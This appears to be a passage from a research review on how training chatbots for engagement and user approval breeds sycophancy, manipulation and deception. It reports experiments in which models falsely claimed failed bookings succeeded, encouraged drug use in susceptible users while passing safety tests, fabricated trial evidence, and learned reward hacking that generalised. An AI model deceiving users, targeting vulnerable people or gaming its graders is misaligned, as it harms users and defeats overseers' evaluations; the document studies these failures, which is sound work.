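OpenAI and Cursor rewarded approval or useful work, and increased usage followed. Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to invented friends, mentors and characters, optimised for engagement directly. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues started from a language model with 6 billion parameters, which was small even then. They trained a second model on millions of past chats to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted engagement.

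This method selected among replies without changing the chatbot's weights. Even so, it increased the average number of messages users sent per session by up to 70%. Reward models trained on more data worked better. In a 30-day test with separate groups of new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three targets for the reward model to predict: whether the conversation would continue, whether the user would keep the reply rather than press the button for a different one, and a combination of the two.

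| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Even when every user is human, "usage" covers more than one quantity. When Chai chose replies that prolong the conversation, sessions became much longer, but more users returned a month later when it chose replies that people didn't reject. A firm that wants loyal customers therefore has some reason not to maximise session length. Chai also tried choosing replies by their predicted star ratings. Avoiding replies likely to get only one or two stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, while aiming for the top rating made little or no difference. Approval and time spent are related, but the link was fairly weak on Chai's platform.

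Chai's experiment is the clearest documented case of a company optimising a chatbot for engagement, and it required neither a learned goal nor an advanced model. The researchers measured only engagement, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone was worse off. People use such an app for entertainment and may have wanted longer chats. The researchers planned to extend the experiment by alternately retraining the chatbot and the scoring model on the latest conversations.

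### What each company has disclosed

| Company | How user reactions affect replies | Tests between versions | Usage target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on thumbs and side-by-side choices | Preferences and daily return | 5% more daily users by the end of 2025 |
| Cursor | Training on accepted suggestions, edits and users' responses | Kept edits, dissatisfied messages and speed | None mentioned |
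| Chai Research, 2023 | Ranking replies by predicted engagement | Conversation length and retention | Retention after 30 days |

The OpenAI row describes 2025 and combines company statements with reports from employees. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it still uses clicks as a reward, or whether it still uses daily return rates to choose between candidate models. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it uses thumbs feedback as a score. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other developers train on fixed datasets or use paid raters, and release a new model only every few months. If so, Cursor's rapid loop is unusual, and most chat models adapt to their users much more slowly.

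The most direct evidence for the usage explanation would be a company scoring individual replies by whether the user returned the next day. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one trained on whether users came back the next day might both be warm, agreeable and quick to offer more help.

### How sycophantic the models are

Sycophancy is widespread among AI models, whereas one might expect to find it mostly in products that train on clicks if user feedback were the main cause. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study published in Science, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a harmful set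 that included deception and forgery.

The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts with that verdict, so the comparison exaggerates the ordinary gap between models and people, but the models still often approved of conduct that readers had condemned. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

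Cheng and colleagues measured how common sycophancy was in finished models but didn't vary their training, so their results don't show what caused it. The cause might have been user clicks, hired raters, the examples of good answers used in fine-tuning or the text used in pretraining. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which even carefully filtered training data produced sycophancy. Removing thumbs-button feedback from training might therefore reduce a model's sycophancy without eliminating it.

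FIGS tests eight recent models. Another AI plays a user who brings up a problem and keeps pressing over five messages, and a judge model scores the whole conversation. Grok 4.6 gave in to the user or flattered them in 26% of the sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. About a third of the failures were severe. The researchers wrote scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where they could, kept ones that another model had failed, so the rates don't represent everyday use, but they do show that sycophancy persisted in models after GPT-4o.

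Telling a model to put accuracy first cut the failures from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra, but it often made models cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misdescribed users' feelings in 42% of the scenarios that tested this, up from about 5%. A prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth lowered Gemini's sycophancy to 25% without making it cold, though the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. These models can therefore disagree with users, and developers can get much more disagreement without retraining. Developers are largely left to decide how much warmth to give up in exchange.

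Sycophancy shows little sign of growing steadily. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini and finds that average sycophancy rose between 2.0 and 2.5, then fell back to roughly its earlier level in 3.0. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) put 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. If optimisation pressure were making the industry's models steadily more sycophantic, these tests should show some increase, but they might miss one that appears only in longer conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann rated only the first reply in that comparison, while in FIGS 94% of the failures came after the first reply.

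### Whether customers want more flattery

Cheng and colleagues think the market encourages sycophancy. In experiments with 2,405 people, participants trusted sycophantic replies more and were more inclined to use the model again. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Participants across the study rated the two kinds of model as equally objective, so they evidently couldn't tell that one was taking their side.

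Conlon and Schwardmann found what looks like the opposite. Their 1,500 participants made economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and some first discussed them with a chatbot. Those who used a more sycophantic version found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard version. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was only weakly significant.

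The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. In the Stanford experiment, people preferred a sycophantic model, about as agreeable as leading commercial systems, to a less agreeable one. In the economic experiment, people slightly preferred a standard chatbot, also typical of the market, to a more agreeable one. Customers may therefore want roughly the amount of flattery they already get. That would explain the flat trend since 2024, and it would also mean that customers won't push developers to reduce sycophancy. GPT-4o's HH version is evidence that the amount people want can change, since users in A/B tests returned more often to a model that the wider public soon found absurd.

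The economic experiment also suggests that flattering advice does not always do harm. After talking to the standard chatbot, people who had initially leaned in opposite directions made decisions that were about 0.2 standard deviations closer together, even though the chatbot had given 63% more arguments for each person's initial view than against it. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the groups to move apart. Participants seem to have learned something from the arguments on the other side. The extra-sycophantic version removed most of this benefit but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

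These tasks were short, many had money at stake, and some had a correct answer. The Stanford results suggest that the same habit does more damage when a person wants to hear that a quarrel was someone else's fault.

### Lawsuits, laws and advertising

Courts and legislators might punish flattery even if customers don't. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, families accuse the company of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o, and a support group had collected 250 cases of harm, most of them involving ChatGPT. A lawsuit can make a firm pay for harm that never shows up in its ratings. Lawsuits work best for severe harm with a clear record of the conversation, and poorly for gradual harm, such as a user slowly becoming less willing to apologise.

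California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors to take breaks. An earlier draft would also have restricted reward schedules designed to encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part. The law addresses some effects of engagement but still allows companies to optimise for it. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the Stanford study, wants stricter standards and calls sycophancy a safety issue that needs regulation.

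The commercial incentives may be getting stronger. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced advertisements to ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in February 2026. Extra messages from people on these plans can now earn OpenAI money as well as cost it money. No public evidence shows that advertising has changed how the company trains its models.

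## What experiments show when models are trained to please or persuade

Laboratory experiments can test the link between reward and harm more directly than the GPT-4o case, because researchers choose the reward, train an open model on it and compare the model's behaviour before and after. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o with a different reward to see which signal made it flatter people. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used feedback from simulated people to reward models for getting good ratings, winning over an audience or changing a juror's mind. Harmful behaviour usually increased, by amounts ranging from barely detectable to very large.

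### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then updated the chatbot to favour replies like those in the thumbs-up group and avoid replies like those in the thumbs-down group. The updated chatbot held a new batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

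The experiments used four settings. In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use and wants permission to give in to it. In booking assistance, the user asks for a table or a flight, but the booking system always returns an error that only the chatbot can see. In action advice, the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, and users who go ahead enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards. In political questions, the user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that reveal the user's own.

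| Setting | Average rating before | Average rating after | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking assistance | 2.9 | 8.3 | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded |
| Action advice | 8.4 | 9.5 | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 | To endorse even extreme views |

Before training, the model mostly behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The trained model told a recovering heroin user, nervous about a food critic's visit, that a small hit was a great idea. It assured a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication wouldn't make much difference. When a restaurant's reservation system was down, it told a couple that it had booked their anniversary dinner.

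This outcome was not inevitable, even with such badly behaved raters, because the method finds better-scoring replies only by random sampling, and the best-scoring replies contradicted the model's safety training. The model seems to have reached those replies in small steps, as each round favoured replies slightly more indulgent than the last.

The results in therapy talk are closer to extreme sycophancy than to manipulation, because those users already wanted the model to agree with them. Action advice is the better example of manipulation, because its users were undecided and training made the model much better at getting them to go ahead.

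### Singling out susceptible users

Few real people would give a thumbs-up to a therapy chatbot that recommended heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated their therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Each conversation came with notes, like those from a chatbot's memory feature, that described the susceptible minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else normally.

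The researchers gave the trained model two nearly identical sets of notes about a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and family. The model offered to help him find the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more.

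Training would produce this split because the two groups rate harmful replies differently. A model trained only on susceptible users raised their average rating from 4.3 to 8.6, but independent users gave the same model 1.4, down from 6.8. Harming everyone would therefore raise the overall average only if more than about 55% of users were susceptible. If only 2% were, harming everyone would cut the average from 6.7 to 1.6, so the model could raise its ratings with harmful replies only by giving them selectively to susceptible users.

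The model trained on the 2% mix scored 6.5 with susceptible users and 7.1 with the others, so both groups were happier than before. The overall average rose by about 0.39 points, of which only about 0.04 came from the susceptible group. A developer tracking average satisfaction would have seen a real improvement for 98% of users and almost no sign of what was happening to the other 2%.

Memory notes that call someone gullible are an unusually clear signal. In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues replaced them with arbitrary notes saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. They also removed the notes altogether. When the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, the model gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

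But half of the users in these follow-ups were susceptible, so wrong guesses lowered the model's ratings only a little. Given the ratings above, a harmful reply earns a higher expected rating than a harmless one only when the user is more than about 55% likely to be susceptible. To reach that threshold, a cue needs to be only about 1.25 times as common among susceptible users as among others if half of all users are susceptible, but about 60 times as common if 2% are. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation might pick up evidence that strong, but a single message rarely contains it. The experiments didn't combine subtle cues with a 2% minority, so their most alarming result applies to models that have a good deal of information about their users.

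### Tests and filters that missed the harm

Standard safety tests barely detected the change. The model trained on the 2% mix scored 0.13 on a test of whether a model changes its answers to suit the user, against 0.14 before training, and its score on a toxicity test fell from 0.12 to 0.10. Higher scores are worse on both tests. The model trained only on susceptible users scored worse, at 0.21 and 0.18, but neither score was high enough to suggest that a chatbot would recommend heroin. The test questions contained no sign of a susceptible user, so they did not trigger the behaviour.

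Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly fell, but the model's test scores improved to 0.06 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the model was safer than the original.

Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. It told someone who wanted tickets to *Swan Lake* that the ballet's slow pace might not suit them, without mentioning that the ticket system was down. The filter missed many such replies, even though its input included the error message and its instructions listed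 hiding errors as an example of deception.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned the behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Ideal reweighting only makes existing replies more or less common. Real training also generalises, so a consistent preference for slightly more indulgent replies can teach a model to give far more indulgent ones that the filter would have rejected. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if the remaining ratings still favour indulgence.

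### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience rather than flatter a single user. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the winning version. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The model was instructed throughout to stay faithful to the source.

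The researchers then ran contests between each trained model and its original version. Another AI system, GPT-4o, checked the texts for misrepresentation, populist language, encouragement of unsafe acts and "disinformation", defined as any number not in the source. The table shows the main results, with each model's gain in the contests beside the change in these behaviours after the same training.

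| Task and model | Training | Wins above 50% | Share of texts with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | Misrepresentation: 2.28% to 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 5.70% to 6.97% |
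| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.66% to 4.79% |

El and Zou's abstract combines figures from different rows in some cases. They write that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain is from rejection fine-tuning and the rise is from text feedback. The version that gained 6.3 points misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. For elections, they pair Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Llama's own increases were 26.2% and 8.5%, so the mismatch doesn't always exaggerate the harm. The social media figures are paired correctly. The "increase in sales" is also based on the share of contests won, about 56%, not the number of products sold.

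Relative increases make small changes in rare faults look large. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches among 1,024 test products. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and found the same rate before and after training in two of the three checks, so this is very weak evidence of any change. Qwen's social media result is much stronger, with about 32 more posts containing invented numbers and counts that barely varied between checks.

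Llama's posts became more popular while their rate of invented numbers fell, so rewarding engagement doesn't always make a model less accurate. Both models' rates ended near 5%, perhaps because that was roughly the rate this audience liked, though two models are far too few to tell. The check is also crude, since it would catch a death toll of 80 where the source reported 78 but miss an invented quotation.

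The results also depended on the audience. The original 20 characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced them with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and place of residence, populist language and misrepresentation still rose, by an average of 19% and 18% respectively. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

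Real people also judged Llama's sales pitches, and they preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. That is close to its 55.9% success rate with simulated customers, so what the model learned in simulation carried over to people. The choices came from only 38 people, and the significance test treated every choice as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

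The human test doesn't show that people fell for false claims. It used 49 products, so at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. Nearly all of the model's advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

### Persuading a simulated juror

The increase in fabrication was far larger when Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models purely for changing someone's mind. They used 1,221 criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, held between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played the juror and gave a probability of guilt after each of three arguments. The reward was essentially

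final probability of guilt − starting probability of guilt

A neutral juror's belief started at 50% and a stubborn juror's at 10%. With the stubborn juror, 100 rounds of training raised the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37 to 86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor invented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, although no trial in the collection took place after 1913.

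Wei and colleagues also tracked 11 misaligned ways of persuading someone. They call the first four in the table distortive and the rest coercive.

| Strategy | What the speaker does |
|---|---|
| False information | Invents evidence |
| Misrepresentation | Distorts a real piece of evidence |
| False promises | Offers rewards that will never come |
| Rumours | Presents gossip or hearsay as evidence |
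| Belief coercion | Dictates the verdict or probability the juror should reach |
| Authority impersonation | Gives orders in the voice of an official |
| Procedural manipulation | Misstates the rules, such as the burden of proof |
| Social punishment | Uses group pressure to force agreement |
| Creating dependency | Makes the listener reliant on the speaker |
| Discouragement | Undermines the listener's confidence |
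| Threats | Warns of harm if the listener refuses |

The number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. False information, misrepresentation and belief coercion grew most. Belief coercion is doubtful evidence of misalignment, because urging a jury to convict is part of a prosecutor's job. The fabrication count is better evidence, because the model had instructions to be honest about what it presented.

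The researchers also analysed 8,800 sets of arguments to find which strategies were associated with larger changes in belief, after adjusting for differences between cases and prompts. Inventing and distorting evidence ranked near the top, but so did some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument. Honest persuasion could therefore earn reward too, but the reward did not favour it over fabrication.

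Fabrication is especially effective in this experiment because the juror is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true, and no defence lawyer is present to object. A real juror would probably distrust video evidence in a nineteenth-century theft trial. The setup is closer to a customer who can't check a salesperson's claims than to a courtroom.

### Lies, mistakes and excuses

A model that makes a false claim may be lying, or it may be hallucinating and believe the claim. Wei and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by showing the models their own false claims from the start, middle and end of training, along with the evidence, and asking whether each was true. They asked once outside the trial and once during it, when the judge interrupted the prosecutor and demanded a truthful answer.

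When asked about their own false claims, models sometimes recognised them as false, which suggests deception, and sometimes accepted them as true, which suggests hallucination. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, yet the trained models were worse than the originals at recognising the same claims. The trained models made more mistakes when answering as the prosecutor than when answering outside the trial.

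The researchers interpret the extra mistakes in court as hallucination under pressure. But a prosecutor who had lied would also have a reason to keep lying to the judge, and the test would count that as hallucination. Answers given outside the trial mostly avoid this problem. Even so, a model that can recognise a false claim when asked may not have considered whether it was true while writing the argument.

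Williams and colleagues looked for motives by having a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme test, where thousands of doctors were described as certain that a drug would kill the user, the model wrote that the doctors were wrong. In rare cases it wrote openly about exploiting a user's vulnerability.

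The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. They repeatedly pressed the model in their instructions to explain its deepest motives, so it may have made some up. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what produced a reply. Still, the reasoning usually looks more like excuses for a trained habit than a plan to deceive.

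### Carry-over to settings outside training

After Wei and colleagues trained models to act as prosecutors, the models also fabricated more in two settings they had never trained on, one where a seller persuades someone to view a house and one where a nutritionist persuades a patient to change their diet. The larger of the two main models more than doubled its fabrications per conversation. Both settings are still persuasion games with a fixed list of facts, so the finding doesn't show that the models became dishonest in general.

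Behaviour carried over less consistently among the four feedback settings. A model that Williams and colleagues had trained only on action advice also lied about bookings, and its average rating there rose from 2.9 before any training to 7.7. After training on political questions, the booking rating instead fell slightly, to 2.5. These two studies mostly show models carrying a behaviour over to situations where similar behaviour would be rewarded, although other researchers have found much broader misalignment after narrow training.

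### Which safeguards worked on the prosecutor

Telling the model which strategies to avoid helped only a little. Before RL, a full list of permitted and forbidden strategies reduced misaligned strategies by 6% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% in the 8-billion one. Training on clean examples first reduced them by 16% to 45%, but most of that benefit disappeared once the model trained on the juror's belief alone. The model sometimes listed the forbidden strategies correctly in its written reasoning just before using them.

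Changing the reward worked much better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the model used, so a strategy increased the reward only if it raised the juror's probability of guilt by more than 30 percentage points. Together with the written rules, the penalty cut misaligned strategies by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. Adding clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, increased the reductions to 72% and about 60%.

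This combination still improved persuasion by 31% in the smaller model and 48.5% in the larger, but training without a penalty improved it much more. Both small models reached a balance of persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Coercion fell more than distortion, and the penalised models still misstated evidence.

After being taught to spot fabrications, the models recognised false claims nearly perfectly but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. If the fabrications had been mainly honest mistakes, better recognition should have reduced them. Reducing them evidently also required an incentive to avoid them, which the penalty provided.

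These results support the view that developers can correct such faults if they can measure them. The penalty depended on an AI judge that could compare every claim with a complete list of evidence. No such list exists for most advice about marriage or careers, and a chatbot trained against a weaker judge might learn subtler faults, as the booking assistant did.

### How much simulated people can show

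| | Williams and colleagues | El and Zou | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Llama-3 8B; Gemma-2 from 2B to 27B | Llama-3.1 8B; Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B |
| What earned reward | High user ratings | Being the preferred text | A rise in the juror's belief |
| Simulated audience | Llama-3 8B or GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5 35B |
| Main judge of harm | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Qwen3.5 35B |
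| Role of real people | None in training or testing | 38 people compared sales pitches | Students checked the AI judge |

Sceptics can fairly object that the researchers built audiences that were easy to exploit. The booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the action-advice scenario always turned out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues admit this but reply that a small minority of such users is enough for the problem to arise, as the 2% experiment showed. This reply is strong for products that hold detailed information about their users, but weaker for others. The researchers add that measuring how often this happens in practice would require experiments with real use, which would be expensive and ethically difficult.

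They also cite work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions, but expect hired raters to be harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater. They observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. Optimising for feedback may have contributed to these cases, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

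Real users might instead reduce the problem. El and Zou acknowledge that people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which their simulated audience could not easily do. Cursor makes a similar argument about programmers. But El and Zou also point out that AI assistants may increasingly shop on people's behalf, in which case a simulated customer would be realistic.

The AI judges are a smaller worry. In Wei and colleagues' study, people who reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 conversations agreed with 95% of them, though seeing the verdicts may have swayed them. The same model served as juror, judge and source of the penalty, so training could have exploited its blind spots. The safeguards produced a similar pattern with a juror from another company, DeepSeek.

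Model size is a more serious limitation. The largest model in any of these training experiments had 27 billion parameters, and a frontier model might resist bad feedback better or exploit it more skilfully. However, harm increased in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved much like the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues also cite a July 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers in a simulated business. This test shows that the behaviour occurs in a frontier model, but not which part of the model's training produced it.

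None of the experiments produced a model that planned far ahead. Most of the feedback training covered only one or two replies. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten replies, training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly further. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective over long conversations. So far, the results show models learning to get a good next rating or succeed in the current trial, a much shorter horizon than the one that makes a takeover worthwhile in Cotra's story.

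## Whether a narrow habit becomes a general motive

People who agree that behaviour drifts still disagree about whether training gives a model aims that outlast the task, as a takeover would require.

The chat model in the earlier example ends its replies with questions after training that rewards long conversations. It would look more like a model with a goal if it also prolonged exchanges in settings that training never covered, such as email, or if it left a story unfinished for a user who had told it to stop asking questions. Its reaction to learning that the developer now rewards short conversations would show what the goal was. A model that wanted long conversations would keep prolonging them, while a reward-seeking model, which chooses actions because it expects them to score well with whatever grades them, would start cutting them short.

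Each of these signs has a less worrying explanation. Habits can spread to similar settings, as fabrication did when Wei and colleagues took models they had trained to act as prosecutors and had them sell houses. A capable model can vary its methods within a conversation without having a goal that lasts beyond it. And a model that follows the reward may be trying to serve the developer, using the reward as evidence of what the developer wants.

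### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on incorrect medical advice, flawed financial guidance and wrong answers to maths problems.

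Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether such training also makes models lie. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on code, maths or medical answers, using a correct and a faulty version of each dataset. They then tested the models with MASK, a benchmark that uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes and compares this with its answer under pressure. An answer that contradicts the model's belief counts as dishonest. In one case, the model has to talk to a customer about a product it believes contains harmful substances.

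Faulty training data usually made the model less honest. When the scenario supplied the relevant facts, the model trained on wrong maths scored 34.3 for honesty, compared with 56.9 for the one trained on correct maths. Wrong medical answers lowered the score from 55.1 to 38.0. On prompts about disinformation, insecure code lowered it from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong maths raised it.

Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer. One part of it tests sycophancy.

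| Training data | All deception, correct data | All deception, faulty data | Sycophancy, correct data | Sycophancy, faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 26.8% | 12.5% | 34.9% |
| Maths | 24.0% | 31.1% | 16.3% | 32.6% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 34.5% | 14.0% | 25.6% |

Sycophancy nearly doubled after training on wrong medical answers and almost tripled after training on insecure code, although nobody had rewarded the model for pleasing anyone. A sycophantic model therefore may not have learned sycophancy from user feedback. But judging by the percentages, the sycophancy part of the test has only about 43 questions, so the increase after insecure code is about ten more sycophantic answers. Insecure code barely changed the overall rate of deception, and a dataset with subtler flaws produced more deception (31.6%) than the blatantly flawed one.

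A small amount of bad data was sometimes enough to make a model less honest. When faulty medical answers made up 1% of an ordinary training set, honesty in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% compared with the original model. Llama's fell by only 8%, and its deception rate didn't rise steadily with the amount of bad data. The rate was 25.7% with clean data, 21.1% when 5% of the data was bad, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed in either model, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the drop in honesty.

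In an experiment closer to learning from users, Hu and colleagues simulated about 20,000 conversations between a model and a mix of benign and biased users, then trained the model on the conversations and the users' feedback. Dishonesty on the separate benchmarks rose significantly when only 10% of the users were biased. Williams and colleagues had shown that a small group of users can teach a chatbot to mistreat that group. Hu and colleagues' result suggests that such a group can also make a model less honest on tests that don't involve them.

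These findings show bad behaviour appearing in new settings, but it is hard to name an outcome that insecure code, flattery and lies about a product would all serve. Narrowly trained models also misbehave much more on some questions than on others, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity on the same questions before any narrow training. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong example.

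### When the narrow habit is cheating

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues found that models that learned to hack harmless tasks went on to misbehave elsewhere. A model trained on wrong medical advice, which is harmful in itself, might simply be learning to do harm, but that explanation doesn't apply here because the tasks were harmless.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied training closer to the reinforcement learning (RL) that companies use to build their products. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this and similar work as showing that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. It attributes this to the model coming to treat the grader's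 approval as a target separate from doing the task. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a similar progression from a shortcut that exploits one weakness to a general strategy of pursuing whatever an evaluator will reward.

Developers can limit the spread by changing the instructions that surround the hack. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, for instance by instructing it to pass the tests by any means. The model takes the same shortcut and earns the same reward, but it no longer violates its instructions. The reduced spread suggests that generalisation depends partly on whether the model had reason to treat the shortcut as wrong, and not only on the reward.

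Højmark and colleagues call inoculation a partial remedy. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) warn that common fixes for emergent misalignment can hide it behind contextual triggers. For example, a model might behave well in ordinary chat but misbehave when a prompt resembles the instructions in its training data. A developer who tested only ordinary chat would think the fix had worked.

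### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about reward, which the spread of a habit alone can't show. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. This can vary by setting. For example, a model might rely on habits of pleasing people in chat but think explicitly about graders when writing code.

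Telling a model what its grader prefers doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style. So they changed the model's beliefs by further training it to predict the text of thousands of fake memos, news articles and textbooks they had generated. The documents described what the grader and other parties liked, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

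In one version the documents present the grader as favouring list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users as favouring ordinary loops. A second copy of the same model gets documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader likes them and users don't) − (share when users like them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference when the two parties disagree. The documents have to make them disagree because the model's beliefs about one party affect its beliefs about another. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, and started writing them.

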